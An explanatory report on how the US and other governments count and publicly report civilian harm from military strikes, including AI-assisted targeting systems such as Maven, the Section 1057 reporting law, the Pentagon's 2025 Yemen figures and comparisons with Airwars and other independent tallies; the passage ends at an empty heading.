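# Public reporting of civilian harm from AI-assisted military targeting

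## AI-assisted targeting and the existing duties to report civilian harm

AI-assisted targeting is the use of artificial intelligence to detect, identify, rank or recommend military targets, or to estimate the effects of a strike, while a person formally decides whether to attack. Most of the software is what militaries call decision-support systems, which give commanders recommendations or analysis but do not release weapons. These systems differ from autonomous weapons, which can select and engage a target without a further human decision and have drawn much of the public debate about AI in war.

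Civilian harm means civilian casualties (civilians killed or physically injured) and damage to homes, infrastructure and services. Governments and outside groups were counting it before AI was used in targeting. In 2017, Congress required the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) to report each year on civilian casualties from its operations. Legislators and campaigners now want public reports on the harm that follows when AI helps choose targets. How much those reports could disclose depends partly on which stage of a strike uses AI and partly on existing reporting duties.

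### Where AI enters the kill chain

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The US military commonly divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In practice the steps overlap and staffs go back and forth between them.

To find a target, analysts search satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals for something of military interest. AI can help through object detection, in which a model trained on labelled images marks a vehicle or launcher in a new image and gives it a category and a confidence score. Such models can perform badly where the terrain or weather differs from that in the training images. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), published in the online law and policy journal Just Security, lists this weakness among the risks to civilians.

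Next the staff fix the target's exact position and track its movements. AI can help by fusing data from several sensors, for example by attributing a radar return, a telephone signal and a moving shape on video to one truck. A fusion error can be harder to notice than a detection error because the truck is real and only the identity attached to it is wrong.

Most of the staff work falls in the targeting step. Planners build the case that a place or person is a lawful and worthwhile target, nominate the target for approval, and choose the munition and aim point (weaponeering). They also estimate collateral damage, meaning the civilian deaths and destruction that the chosen weapon would probably cause. Software can draft and rank nominations, propose a weapon for each target, and flag signs of civilian life near the aim point.

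In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that by the 2026 war with Iran, planners were using AI for more than finding a way to destroy a given object. They also asked the software which weapons suited which targets, and then had it assemble the kill chains. The older process involved many planners with different expertise, who checked one another's work. Clark considers an AI system's reasoning almost impossible to follow by comparison. That matters for any later inquiry, because investigators can interview planners about their reasoning.

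At the engagement step, a person authorises the attack and a crew or operator releases the weapon, so the decision to attack is formally a human one. How much human judgement contributes in practice is uncertain, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, especially when they are under pressure and working quickly. Researchers call this tendency automation bias.

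After a strike, analysts assess the result. AI can compare images from before and after and pick out a collapsed roof or a new crater, which helps establish whether the strike destroyed its target. This is weak evidence about civilian harm, since a collapsed roof doesn't show whether anyone was inside. The military reviews whether an operation harmed civilians in a separate civilian harm assessment, which draws on other material.

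### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

The main US system is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that military staff use to apply AI to several of these steps. The US military has used it in targeting since at least 2019, when it contributed to the operation that killed the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. According to Just Security, this became public only in March 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

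Other companies' models now work with Maven. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer submitted a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the declaration, which Just Security cites, a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows that US forces used to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours of the Iran war. That averages about one target every three minutes, which gives an idea of how many decisions an investigator might have to reconstruct. The average does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked in parallel and some of the planning presumably came earlier. On the first day, US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets, ten times what they could have processed before Maven.

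Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, according to press reports. Israel's Lavender system marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and operators reportedly often treated its recommendations as if they were human decisions.

### The count, the weapon and the part AI played

A report on a harmful strike may state how many civilians the strike harmed, whose weapon harmed them, and whether AI contributed to the decision to strike. Each of these requires different evidence, and a government can report one fully without addressing another.

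A count of civilian harm depends on bodies, names, hospital records and witnesses, and on a judgement about who was a civilian. When the Pentagon's totals differ from those of independent organisations such as Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, the cause is often a disagreement over civilian status, according to Just Security's *Incremental Progress on Civilian Harm in the FY2023 National Defense Bill*.

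Fragments, flight records and official admissions can show whose weapon caused civilian harm. The Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, counts only harm from weapons that US forces operated. Its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), which covers 2025, sets out this rule. Harm from a bomb dropped by a US aircraft counts even if a multinational staff planned the strike and a foreign controller on the ground guided the bomb in. The coalition fighting ISIS in Iraq and Syria instead treats all civilian casualties as the result of joint action and does not name the country responsible. One official publication can therefore attribute a death to the United States while another attributes the same death to no single country.

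The Pentagon's rule is based on who fired, regardless of who planned the strike, and militaries use AI mostly in planning. If a US system nominated a target and an ally's aircraft then struck it, the US report would not include any of the deaths.

Whether AI contributed is the hardest of the three questions to answer from outside, because almost all the evidence is in military records. The word "contributed" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a system such as Maven was used somewhere in the staff's workflow, that the system proposed this particular target, or that an error in its output led to the harm. If Maven is in general use, a government could truthfully report that AI was involved in nearly every strike and still tell the public almost nothing about why civilians died. The 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, came early in a heavily AI-assisted campaign. Yet press reports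 blame commanders who bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and Just Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error.

### What Section 1057 requires

The main US duty to publish casualty figures is Section 1057 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2018. (Congress passes a defence policy act of this name every year.) It became law on 12 December 2017, and Congress amended it in 2018, 2019 and 2022. Under the amended text in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense must report by 1 May each year to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses on the civilian casualties that US operations caused in the preceding year. The Secretary must list every operation, down to the single strike or raid, with confirmed or reasonably suspected civilian casualties, and give for each:

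- the date, and the location with the nearest identifiable place where practicable
- whether it took place inside a declared theater of active armed conflict
- the type of operation, with the specific justification or authority for each strike
- the number of civilian and of enemy casualties, with killed and injured separate, as a range if necessary, and with the numbers of men, women and children where practicable
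- a summary of what each completed assessment or investigation determined
- whether the Pentagon interviewed witnesses or visited the site, and if not, why not
- whether it considered information that non-governmental organisations had collected

Other items concern the year as a whole. The Secretary must describe how the Pentagon investigates allegations, which outside allegations it formally investigated, what new policies on civilian harm it has adopted and, in general terms, why its figures differ from those of non-governmental organisations. The report must also define "combatant" and "non-combatant", correct earlier years' reports where needed and include any other matter the Secretary considers relevant.

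The report must be unclassified, but the Secretary may add a classified annex that goes to legislators and not to the public. The unclassified text must respond to every item without relying on the annex. The Pentagon must publish that text when the report goes to Congress, unless the Secretary certifies in writing that publication would threaten national security.

The *Reference Guide* from the campaign group Center for Civilians in Conflict traces how Congress expanded this list year by year. Congress first required only an annual report. The 2018 amendment added the details of each incident, and the 2019 amendment dealt with outside sources of information. In 2022 Congress added the legal justification for each strike, the breakdown by sex and age, the summaries of investigations and the questions about interviews and site visits. It left out other items from the bill it drew on, including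 explanations of how the Pentagon decided that someone was a civilian and why it dismissed claims as not credible.

The older text, which the Pentagon reprinted in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection With United States Military Operations* (2024), also required a description of any condolence payment or other help to victims. The current text drops this requirement, although Congress receives a separate quarterly report on such payments.

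The Pentagon's compliance has been uneven. Its report on 2022 was due on 1 May 2023, but it produced the document in March 2024. The file name of the Department of War's public copy of the report on 2025 carries the date 6 August 2026, three months past the deadline. In the first of these reports, the Pentagon acknowledged no civilian casualties for 2022 but added six incidents from 2018 to 2021. It put the enemy casualty numbers for those earlier incidents in a classified annex, though the statute requires the unclassified text to cover such numbers. In the report on 2025, it published no enemy casualty numbers for the three Yemen strikes in which it acknowledged civilian casualties, and no breakdown into men, women and children. The statute requires that breakdown only where practicable, which gives the Pentagon considerable discretion. The Pentagon did meet the newer duty to account for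 interviews and site visits. It reported that it conducted neither in Yemen because the area was contested.

Even a perfect Section 1057 report would not include the total number of strikes, which readers need to calculate the rate of civilian harm. The Secretary has to list the operations that harmed civilians, but not the number that caused no civilian harm. Until 2022, Congress also required a count of US strikes against terrorist targets outside areas of active hostilities, a duty that the Center for Civilians in Conflict also records.

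It is unclear whether the law still requires these reports. Section 1057 was set to expire seven years after enactment, on 12 December 2024, and the Center for Civilians in Conflict lists no extension in its entry for the fiscal year 2025 defence act. The Pentagon has nevertheless continued to report. It cites Section 1057 "as amended" as the basis for both the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025), which covers operations in 2024, and the report on 2025. Either Congress renewed the duty in a later provision or the Pentagon is reporting voluntarily. If the duty has expired, an amendment adding an AI item to the section would first have to revive it.

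### No duty to disclose the use of AI

As of December 2026, Section 1057 does not require the Pentagon to state whether AI contributed to a strike that harmed civilians, and probably no other US law does. None of the items in the section, as amended through 2023, mentions AI. None of the duties that the Center for Civilians in Conflict lists, through the defence act for fiscal year 2025, mentions it either. Just Security described the military AI bills that senators introduced in May and June 2026 as among the first serious attempts in Congress to set safeguards in this field, so an earlier requirement is unlikely.

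The published reports reflect this. The Pentagon's report on 2025 describes at length how the department assesses civilian harm but never mentions AI or Maven. It records that a US air strike on the Yemeni port of Ras Isa killed 80 civilians, but not whether software helped select the port as a target.

The Secretary could disclose AI's role in civilian harm without a new law. The clause on other relevant matters is broad enough to cover it, and the required summary of each investigation would be a natural place to record a faulty AI recommendation if investigators had found one. But both depend on the Pentagon's willingness to disclose. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy is of little help because it deals with autonomous weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that members of the House Armed Services Committee want to extend it to software for planning and target development.

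All of this concerns US law, and Section 1057 binds only the Pentagon. The absence of an AI item in Section 1057 does not determine what the United Kingdom, the Netherlands or Israel must publish, which depends on each country's own law.

### The public, Congress and the military itself

A fact about a strike can reach the public, or only legislators, or only people inside the military. Proposals for "transparency" often don't specify which of these audiences should receive the information.

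Outside groups have to work with the public version. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (August 2026), for instance, used the Pentagon's own figures for Yemen and called for two of the strikes to be investigated as possible war crimes. Nobody could have used the public version to question the role of an AI system.

Congress can receive much more. Besides the classified annex, a provision in the fiscal year 2024 act requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of any incident in which US forces are involved in an attack or hostilities, including the numbers of combatant and civilian casualties. The following year's act added twice-yearly briefings on execute orders, which the President or the Secretary issues to start operations, and on the legal issues they raise. Neither duty covers AI, as the Center for Civilians in Conflict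 describes them in its guide, but members who attend a closed briefing can ask about it.

The military keeps the fullest record of civilian harm internally. A Pentagon instruction of December 2023 requires commands to assess possible civilian harm no matter how sensitive the operation is, document its causes and archive the results. The teams that do this, called civilian harm assessment cells, can use surveillance video and operational planning data, which the Department of War says are not available to outside organisations. Audit logs would belong with this material. They record what a system showed, to whom and when, and what the person then did. The Pentagon's published list of sources for an assessment does not mention such logs, although "operational planning data" might include them.

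The Pentagon's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, can examine how well this system works. It did so in its evaluation of the department's plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026), but the public can read only a redacted version. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) is a public account, required by Congress, of the office that is supposed to spread good practice through the forces. That office shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an official report that The Intercept (2026) revealed.

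## How a military arrives at its casualty figure

The Pentagon's annual total is the sum of separate civilian harm assessments. Each assessment starts with a report that a US operation may have hurt someone. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (December 2023) sets out what a command should do with that report. A death is included in the published total only if it passes every stage of the procedure, so a real death can be left out at any stage.

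### From a report of harm to a published entry

Suppose that an air strike kills two people in a house at night, and that a surviving relative wants the US military to know.

The command may learn of the deaths from its own forces, who assess the results of their engagements and must report any sign of civilian casualties to the civilian harm assessment cell. Often they have little evidence except aerial video. The BBC's *Islamic State* explains that in the campaign against ISIS, such video could not show civilians hiding in a building or lying under its rubble. A crew that sees only a house collapse may therefore have no sign of casualties to report.

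Otherwise the relative, a journalist or an aid group has to report the deaths to the command. The instruction requires regional commands to keep public channels open for these reports, including one online. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had no such channel when Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties from the January 2026 US attack on Venezuela, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Airwars then asked the Pentagon, which a bereaved family would be much less likely to do. The Pentagon directed Airwars to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

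Once a report arrives, the cell checks it for what the instruction calls baseline information: the date, time and specific location; some indication of death, injury or damage; and some indication that US forces may have caused it. If anything is missing, staff should go back to the source "as appropriate and practicable". A relative who reports harm may know the neighbourhood but not the coordinates, may have fled since, and may not know whose aircraft was involved. In its report on 2025, the Department of War acknowledges that it could not assess some reports because they contained too little information, but does not say how many.

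In the initial review, staff check for duplicate reports and then search the military's operational records for a matching strike, allowing a margin around the reported time and place. If they find none, they may recommend closing the case. The Department of Defense told Congress that Africa Command closed five reports of civilian harm in 2024, four of them because it could not match the report to any military strike or other use of force. Outsiders can't tell whether such a case was closed correctly, because another country's aircraft caused the harm, or wrongly, because the military's log has a gap or a mistaken coordinate.

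The matching seems to have failed in at least one case. In 2018, the British government told Parliament that one of its air strikes had killed a civilian in eastern Syria on 26 March that year. Britain was a member of the coalition against ISIS, but according to Airwars, the coalition's investigators concluded that no coalition strike in the area matched the report.

If staff find a plausible match, a unit that took no direct part in the operation assesses whether the operation "more likely than not" harmed civilians. Under the instruction, this test is met if there is reason to believe that US forces harmed civilians and the other information does not give greater reason to believe the opposite. Read literally, the test is fairly favourable to the person making the report, because evenly balanced evidence is enough. Assessors don't need imagery to find that civilians were harmed. If they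 can't settle on a number, they may give a range or just its upper end.

Even so, the assessors weigh the relative's account against what the military already believed about the house. If analysts had identified the two dead as fighters before the strike, the assessors may accept that the bombs killed them and still record no civilian casualties. The Pentagon also considers only people whom an operation killed or injured directly, so a patient who died because a strike cut off a hospital's electricity would presumably not count.

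The finished assessment goes to the commander, or someone the commander designates, for approval. The rule against direct involvement applies to the unit that does the assessing but not to the approving commander, who remains accountable for the operations under review. The commander can approve the assessment, return it with guidance, pass it to another command or order a fuller investigation. The instruction sets no general deadline and leaves timelines to each regional commander, and the military does not add the two deaths to its total until the case is finished.

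Publication is a separate decision. Commands are supposed to post reports at least quarterly, with a tracking number for each new incident, the status of pending cases and a brief explanation of rejected ones. In exceptional cases a commander can leave an incident out, for instance if a source provided information in confidence or if publicity might impede the inquiry. Commanders can also withhold details to protect legal proceedings, privacy or classified information. Before release, staff must consider whether individually harmless facts would together reveal how US forces operate.

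The instruction also required the Army to build a single database that would hold reports of harm, operational data and completed assessments in a standard format, and let the public submit information. The Pentagon abandoned the project in 2025, according to The Intercept's account of the Center's unreleased annual report, so the records stay with the individual commands. This makes it hard, even for the Pentagon, to work out how many allegations fail at each stage or why.

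### The report on 2025

The figures in the report on 2025 reflect the assessments that commands had completed by 1 February 2026. The Pentagon submitted them to Congress on 10 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), so they were already six months old. They put the year's toll at 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, against two killed and two injured in 2024. All of the 2025 casualties came from three air strikes in Yemen:

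| Date (2025) | Place | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Sanaa | 5 | 25 |
| 17 April | Ras Isa port | 80 | 171 |
| 28 April | Saada | 68 | 47 |
| Total | | 153 | 243 |

These numbers, 68 killed and 47 injured, come from the Pentagon's table. In the copy on the Senate Armed Services Committee's website, the paragraph on Saada below the table reverses them, giving 47 killed and 68 injured. If the paragraph were right, the year's totals would be 132 killed and 264 injured. The table is probably correct, since the Pentagon's total uses its figures and an official who discussed the report with The Intercept also spoke of 68 deaths. The document shows other signs of hasty editing. The Iranian nuclear site at Fordow is misspelled "Frodo", and the note on the cost of preparing the report is dated 4 April 2025, two days before the first of the three strikes. The error matters more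 than it would in a longer document, because the two versions differ by 21 deaths and the report contains nothing else about Saada that a reader could use to check them.

It is also unclear how the Pentagon arrived at such exact numbers without site visits or witness interviews. For each strike it cites US intelligence, imagery and open-source reporting, which it calls "a significant amount of reliable information". Nobody can count 171 injured people from the air, so the number for Ras Isa presumably came from local reports, or from intelligence that drew on them. The Pentagon does not say whether its figure of 80 deaths at the port is a best estimate or a maximum. The instruction would allow it to publish the upper end of a range, and Senator Jack Reed's *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* (2026) refers to "up to 80 deaths" there.

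The Pentagon made no payments to victims or their families. It judged ex gratia payments, which are voluntary and admit no fault, "not appropriate" for all three strikes and gave no reason. By contrast, after a February 2024 air strike in Al Qaim, Iraq, the coalition contacted the dead man's family to express condolences and was still considering a payment when the Pentagon wrote its report on 2024.

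Another 15 incidents in Yemen and three reports from Somalia were still open. Open cases, like rejected ones, add no deaths to the total, so the Yemen incidents could account for part of the gap between the Pentagon's count of 153 deaths there and the Yemen Data Project's count of at least 238. The Pentagon does not give the dates or places of the 15 incidents, so an organisation that had reported a strike could not tell from the document whether its case was among them.

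That omission may conflict with Section 1057, which also covers "reasonably suspected" cases. Contributors to Just Security asked the Pentagon how it interprets that phrase. The Pentagon lists an operation only after an assessment has met the "more likely than not" standard. If reasonable suspicion is a lower standard, at least some of the 15 incidents probably belonged on the list.

The Pentagon already had a backlog when it published its first required report, on operations in 2017. It had yet to assess 450 reports of civilian casualties from that year, according to Human Rights First's *Pentagon Civilian Casualties Report Contains Glaring Gaps* (2018). Its report on 2024 listed eight allegations from Yemen as under assessment. A year later it gave no outcome for those eight, which may or may not be among the 15.

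The next backlog will probably be much larger. In May 2026 the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions used in the war with Iran. By then his command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence has developed an AI assistant that analyses data on the civilian environment during operations, which is a different task from establishing who died in a past strike. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time for civilian assessments by 97 per cent. Reed complained in August that the Pentagon had still not given Congress a separate account of the Minab school strike.

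Old cases show how long the process can take. In the report on 2025, the Pentagon also acknowledged casualties from two operations in 2018:

- On 27 January 2018, a ground operation with air support in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, killed eight civilians and injured 14. The assessors had witness interviews and site visits to draw on.
- On 1 April 2018, an air strike near El Burr, Somalia, killed a teenage boy. Africa Command had previously acknowledged that the same strike killed a woman and a child.

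More than eight years passed between these operations and the published acknowledgement. The Pentagon does not explain the delay at Al Baghdadi, where the evidence was better than for any of the Yemen strikes. El Burr is more encouraging, because the command reopened its earlier finding after civil society organisations sent new information. It reviewed the strike video using new methods and conducted more interviews. The nine deaths are not included in the 153, which covers only operations in 2025. Anyone who wants the toll for 2018 therefore has to add the corrections from every later report to the original figure, and the toll for 2025 will presumably need the same corrections.

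### Deaths that the definition leaves out

US forces killed more than 120 people in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific in 2025, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). The Pentagon's report lists no civilian casualties from these strikes. Few dispute that the deaths occurred. Singh and Ali's *US military operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, official says* (2026) cites a tally of more than 200 dead since September 2025, compiled from the tolls published after each strike.

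The Pentagon's count of zero civilian casualties from the boat strikes depends on who counts as a civilian. Under the instruction, only civilians "who are protected as such" can be civilian casualties, and the Pentagon excludes people who have lost that protection by taking part in hostilities. The Trump administration calls the people on the boats "narco-terrorists". In its report, the Pentagon also uses that term for the targets of the strikes, and it refers readers to its Law of War Manual for the difference between civilians and combatants. It does not explain which category the dead belonged to, or on what evidence. Human Rights Watch regards the strikes as extrajudicial executions. If the Pentagon counted the dead as civilians, its total for 2025 would rise from 153 to more than 270.

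There was some reason to doubt the classification. The Intercept reports that a high-ranking officer on the Pentagon's Joint Staff said in a classified briefing that some of the people killed in the first strike, on 2 September 2025, may have been victims of human trafficking. Under the instruction, commands are to start an assessment whenever information indicates that there may have been civilian casualties. The published report does not mention an assessment of that strike, though one may exist.

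The classification matters even more because Section 1057 requires the Pentagon to give the number of enemy casualties only for operations that also harmed civilians. If the Pentagon classifies everyone aboard a boat as an enemy, it does not have to list the strike, and the dead are missing from both the enemy and civilian figures.

In nearly identical paragraphs in the reports on 2024 and 2025, the Pentagon attributes the differences between its numbers and other people's to information and method, without mentioning definitions. It says that some organisations interview people on the ground while others rely heavily on media reports, and that such information "can be incomplete or inaccurate" by itself. The Pentagon says it considers this material alongside its own planning data and intelligence.

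This is true but incomplete. Only the military can reliably say whether one of its aircraft was over a particular street at a particular time. But the Pentagon did no interviews or site visits for the three Yemen strikes, so it may well have known less than people on the ground about the number and identity of the victims. The explanation is also too general to settle any actual disagreement. It includes no incident in which the Pentagon and an outside organisation reached different numbers, and no detail on whether they disagreed about the number of bodies, the status of the dead or the nationality of the aircraft.

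### The British standard of proof

In the war against ISIS, two official bodies examined some of the same strikes under different standards. The US-led coalition accepted reports of civilian deaths on the balance of probabilities. The British Ministry of Defence had not explained its standard, which Airwars describes as apparently close to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of a criminal court. A senior US officer told the BBC that the Royal Air Force was "looking for certainty" where there was often none.

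The BBC describes three RAF strikes on which the coalition and the ministry disagreed:

| Strike | Coalition's finding | Ministry's position |
|---|---|---|
| Mosul, 9 January 2017, on a truck bomb | 2 civilians killed | The dead were "highly likely" ISIS fighters |
| Raqqa, 13 August 2017, on a mortar team in a building | 12 civilians killed, 6 injured | No evidence of civilian casualties |
| Bahrah, 20 January 2018, on a fighter | 1 civilian killed | The dead man was armed and "very likely" an extremist |

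For the same three strikes, one official count is 15 civilian deaths and the other is zero. The standard of proof explains only part of the difference. At Mosul and Bahrah, the ministry accepted that the strikes had killed people but disputed who they were. It treated "highly likely" as enough to classify the dead as fighters, but apparently would not have accepted the same degree of confidence to classify them as civilians.

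By the time of the BBC's report, the RAF had used 4,409 bombs and missiles over five years. The ministry claimed to have killed 3,964 ISIS fighters and accepted one civilian death, in a strike on 26 March 2018 in which a motorcyclist crossed the path of a missile from a Reaper drone. A later BBC article, *UK airstrikes on IS may have killed 26 civilians, charity says*, recounts that strike and covers research by Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, which identified nine RAF strikes that probably killed at least 26 civilians between March 2016 and March 2018. In most of the nine, military personnel inside the coalition had first raised the possibility of civilian deaths. The coalition considered the reports credible in all but one.

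The official British figure still appears to be one civilian death. In a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, the government repeated that figure, accepted that there could be civilian casualties "about which we are unaware", and promised to inform Parliament of any further case. The ministry's most recent public account of the subject, *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026), mentions no second death.

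That document, the ministry's summary of an independent consultant's study, makes it hard to treat the figure as a measurement. The ministry has no central register of civilian harm. Technical experts compare each allegation with strike records and dismiss most, either for lack of evidence or because British forces were not operating in the place concerned. Nobody systematically records the allegations or the reasons for dismissing them, so the ministry could not easily find out whether any dismissals were mistaken.

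Many of the people the consultant interviewed took the absence of credible allegations as proof that British precautions work. The precautions may be good, since the study describes careful target selection, long surveillance before strikes and deliberately cautious estimates of collateral damage. But the argument is circular if the organisation taking the precautions also decides which allegations are credible, demands near-certainty and, as the BBC found, never visits a site in Iraq or Syria. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the BBC that the ministry had presented a lack of evidence of civilian harm as evidence that there was none.

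According to an essay in the London Review of Books, a lower standard of proof may produce more false positives, a higher one misses more real cases, and the right choice depends on what an oversight body wants to know. Near-certainty is a sensible standard for convicting a pilot of a crime but a poor one for estimating how many people a bombing campaign killed, because nearly all the errors will be missed deaths. Any public figure for civilian deaths should therefore be published with its standard of proof. The Pentagon does this, but the British ministry had not.

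### The contents of a published entry

Each entry in the Pentagon's report on operations in 2018 gives the date, location, type of operation and numbers of civilians killed and injured (Department of Defense, 2019). The entries for the three Yemen strikes add a few sentences in response to the later amendments. The wording is nearly the same in all three, apart from the dates, places and casualty numbers.

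Commands are supposed to keep a good deal more than this. The instruction lists the minimum data that they should retain on each operation they review, to the extent practicable, and it separately asks assessors to explain how the harm came about. Set against the Yemen entries, the internal record should be much fuller:

| Fact about the strike | Internal record | Published Yemen entries |
|---|---|---|
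| Date and location | Yes | Yes, with the location as a place name |
| Type of operation | Yes | Yes ("Air") |
| Civilians killed and injured | Yes | Yes |
| Authority for the strike | Not on the minimum list | Yes, in one standard phrase |
| Sources used | Yes | Yes, by general category |
| Interviews and site visits | Not on the minimum list | Yes: none took place, with the reason |
| Decision on payment | Not on the minimum list | Yes, without a reason |
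| Description of the target | Yes | No |
| Munition, and whether the strike was planned in advance | Yes | No |
| Units and aircraft involved | Yes | No |
| How the harm came about | Yes | No |
| Lessons and corrective action | Yes | No |
| Use of AI | Not on the minimum list | No |

The Pentagon can choose to publish more. It told Congress that airborne sensors had observed the Al Qaim strike clearly in good weather. Its other fatal incident of 2024 happened at a weapons range in Syria and involved no combat. The Pentagon gave the victims' ages in general terms (one child killed, two injured), attributed the accident to the way the range operated, and reported the assessors' recommendation to build a fence. That entry shows what went wrong and what might prevent a repetition. The entry for Ras Isa, where 80 people died, does not identify the intended target.

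The published entries omit the facts an inquiry into AI would start from: whether staff had planned the strike in advance, what they believed the target to be and which units took part. These facts would help establish what software the staff were using and what it showed them. An assessor who has that information could then ask whether a system such as Maven had proposed the target. The instruction's list is only a minimum, so a command can record the answer, but the assessment procedure does not direct anyone to ask the question.

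## Counts made from public sources

Outside organisations can count the people a military's strikes kill without the military's cooperation. They build these incident counts event by event from news, social media, local records and witnesses. Several organisations did this for the US campaign in Yemen from 15 March to 6 May 2025, in which the Pentagon has acknowledged 153 civilian deaths. Their figures can be at least partly compared, strike by strike, with the Pentagon's.

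### How Airwars builds a count

On the evening of 27 April 2025, air strikes hit four homes in the Thaqban area of Sanaa, the Yemeni capital. Al-Masirah, the television channel of the Houthi movement, which controls the city, first reported eight dead. Airwars' *U.S. Forces in Yemen* now puts the toll at 11 to 13 civilians killed, including eight children and two women, and four injured.

Such an entry begins with Airwars researchers' daily search of local-language news and social media, including residents' groups and Facebook pages that commemorate the dead. The researchers archive what they find. According to Airwars' *Methodology*, they also use propaganda from armed groups if it bears directly on an event, and label it as such.

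The researchers then merge duplicates. Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023), written for the war in Gaza, defines an incident as a time and place at which, according to sources, an explosive weapon killed or injured civilians. Every account of that event goes into one record, so a hundred posts about one strike count as one incident. If nobody knows the exact time, researchers may put several deaths into a single record until they learn more. This can make the incident count too low, but it doesn't affect the death count.

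Airwars takes the latest toll from each source and publishes a minimum and a maximum. If al-Masirah later raised its toll from eight to 11, Airwars would use only the 11. Its researchers count people missing under rubble only if a source says they died. They assume the dead were civilians unless a source suggests otherwise. If sources disagree about whether the dead were civilians or fighters, the minimum for each group is zero.

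Other organizations use different rules. Iraq Body Count, which records violent deaths in Iraq, sets its maximum at the highest number that at least two independent sources have published, so one outlying report can't raise it, as it apparently can under Airwars' rule. The UN mission in Afghanistan had a stricter rule, counting a civilian casualty only when at least three different types of source, such as a victim, a doctor and a local official, supported the report. Strict rules keep out false reports, but they also exclude real deaths that few people saw.

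Airwars locates each incident as precisely as the evidence allows. Researchers record an "exact location" only when imagery shows the strike there. If posts only name a school, researchers record the school as a nearby landmark, because the bomb may have landed beside it. Precision matters if Airwars later submits the case to the Pentagon.

Finally, the researchers compare the accounts with official statements, decide which force was probably responsible and grade the incident. The table lists the grades and the number of incidents in Yemen since January 2025 that received each one. These numbers are the totals in Airwars' *US Forces in Yemen* minus the counts for earlier presidential terms.

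| Grade | Requirement | Incidents | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | The force has accepted responsibility (confirmed), or two or more credible sources report the harm and the force was probably active nearby (fair) | 30 | 224–270 |
| Weak | Only one source | 3 | 0 |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible | 2 | 13–14 |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, another force was probably responsible, or no civilians were harmed | 0 | 0 |

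Airwars's grades don't mean quite the same thing in every war. In Gaza, few sources name Israel because they take its responsibility for granted, so Airwars grades a credible incident there as "fair" if just one source names the force responsible. The standard for "fair" deaths in Gaza is therefore slightly different from the standard in Yemen.

### Five counts of one campaign

The Yemen Data Project recorded at least 238 civilians killed in the campaign, 24 of them children, and 467 injured. Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025* (2025) gives Airwars' count as at least 224 deaths, which matches the minimum in the table above. The article's figure of 258 is Airwars' minimum for all US actions in Yemen from 2002 until the campaign began, not the toll of the campaign. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Yemen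 2025* also gives 224 but takes the number from Airwars, so it is not a separate count.

Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni organisation, did much of its work on the ground. Its staff visited several strike sites and interviewed 59 survivors, relatives, first responders and other witnesses for its report *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), which covers US strikes since December 2023. They also examined weapon remnants and collected death certificates, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. airstrikes targeting Houthis killed scores of civilians in Yemen*. They counted 208 people killed and 341 injured in the 2025 campaign. In its *Calling for Investigation, Accountability, and Redress and Reparation*, Mwatana attributes 39 of the strikes it documented to that campaign.

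The lowest figure comes from the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED), which records political violence around the world. It counted 515 deaths and classed 384 as Houthi fighters and 131 as civilians, according to Yeni Yemen's *International Report*. The Pentagon acknowledges more civilian deaths than that.

| Count | Civilians killed | Strikes or incidents | Killed at Ras Isa | Killed at Saada |
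|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 153 | 3 accepted, 15 open | 80 | 68 |
| Airwars | 224–270 | 35 with alleged civilian harm | at least 84 | 68 |
| Yemen Data Project | at least 238 | 339 strikes in all | 84 | not given |
| Mwatana for Human Rights | 208 | 39 documented | 80 | 68 |
| ACLED | 131 | 461 strikes in all | not given | not given |

The Yemen Data Project and ACLED also disagree about the number of strikes, probably because "strike" has no fixed meaning. In Iraq and Syria, the coalition against ISIS counted one strike whether it dropped one bomb on a vehicle or dozens of bombs from several aircraft on a compound. How strikes are counted has a large effect on any rate of harm. The Yemen Data Project's figures give 0.70 civilians killed per strike, and ACLED's give 0.28.

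### Where the difference comes from

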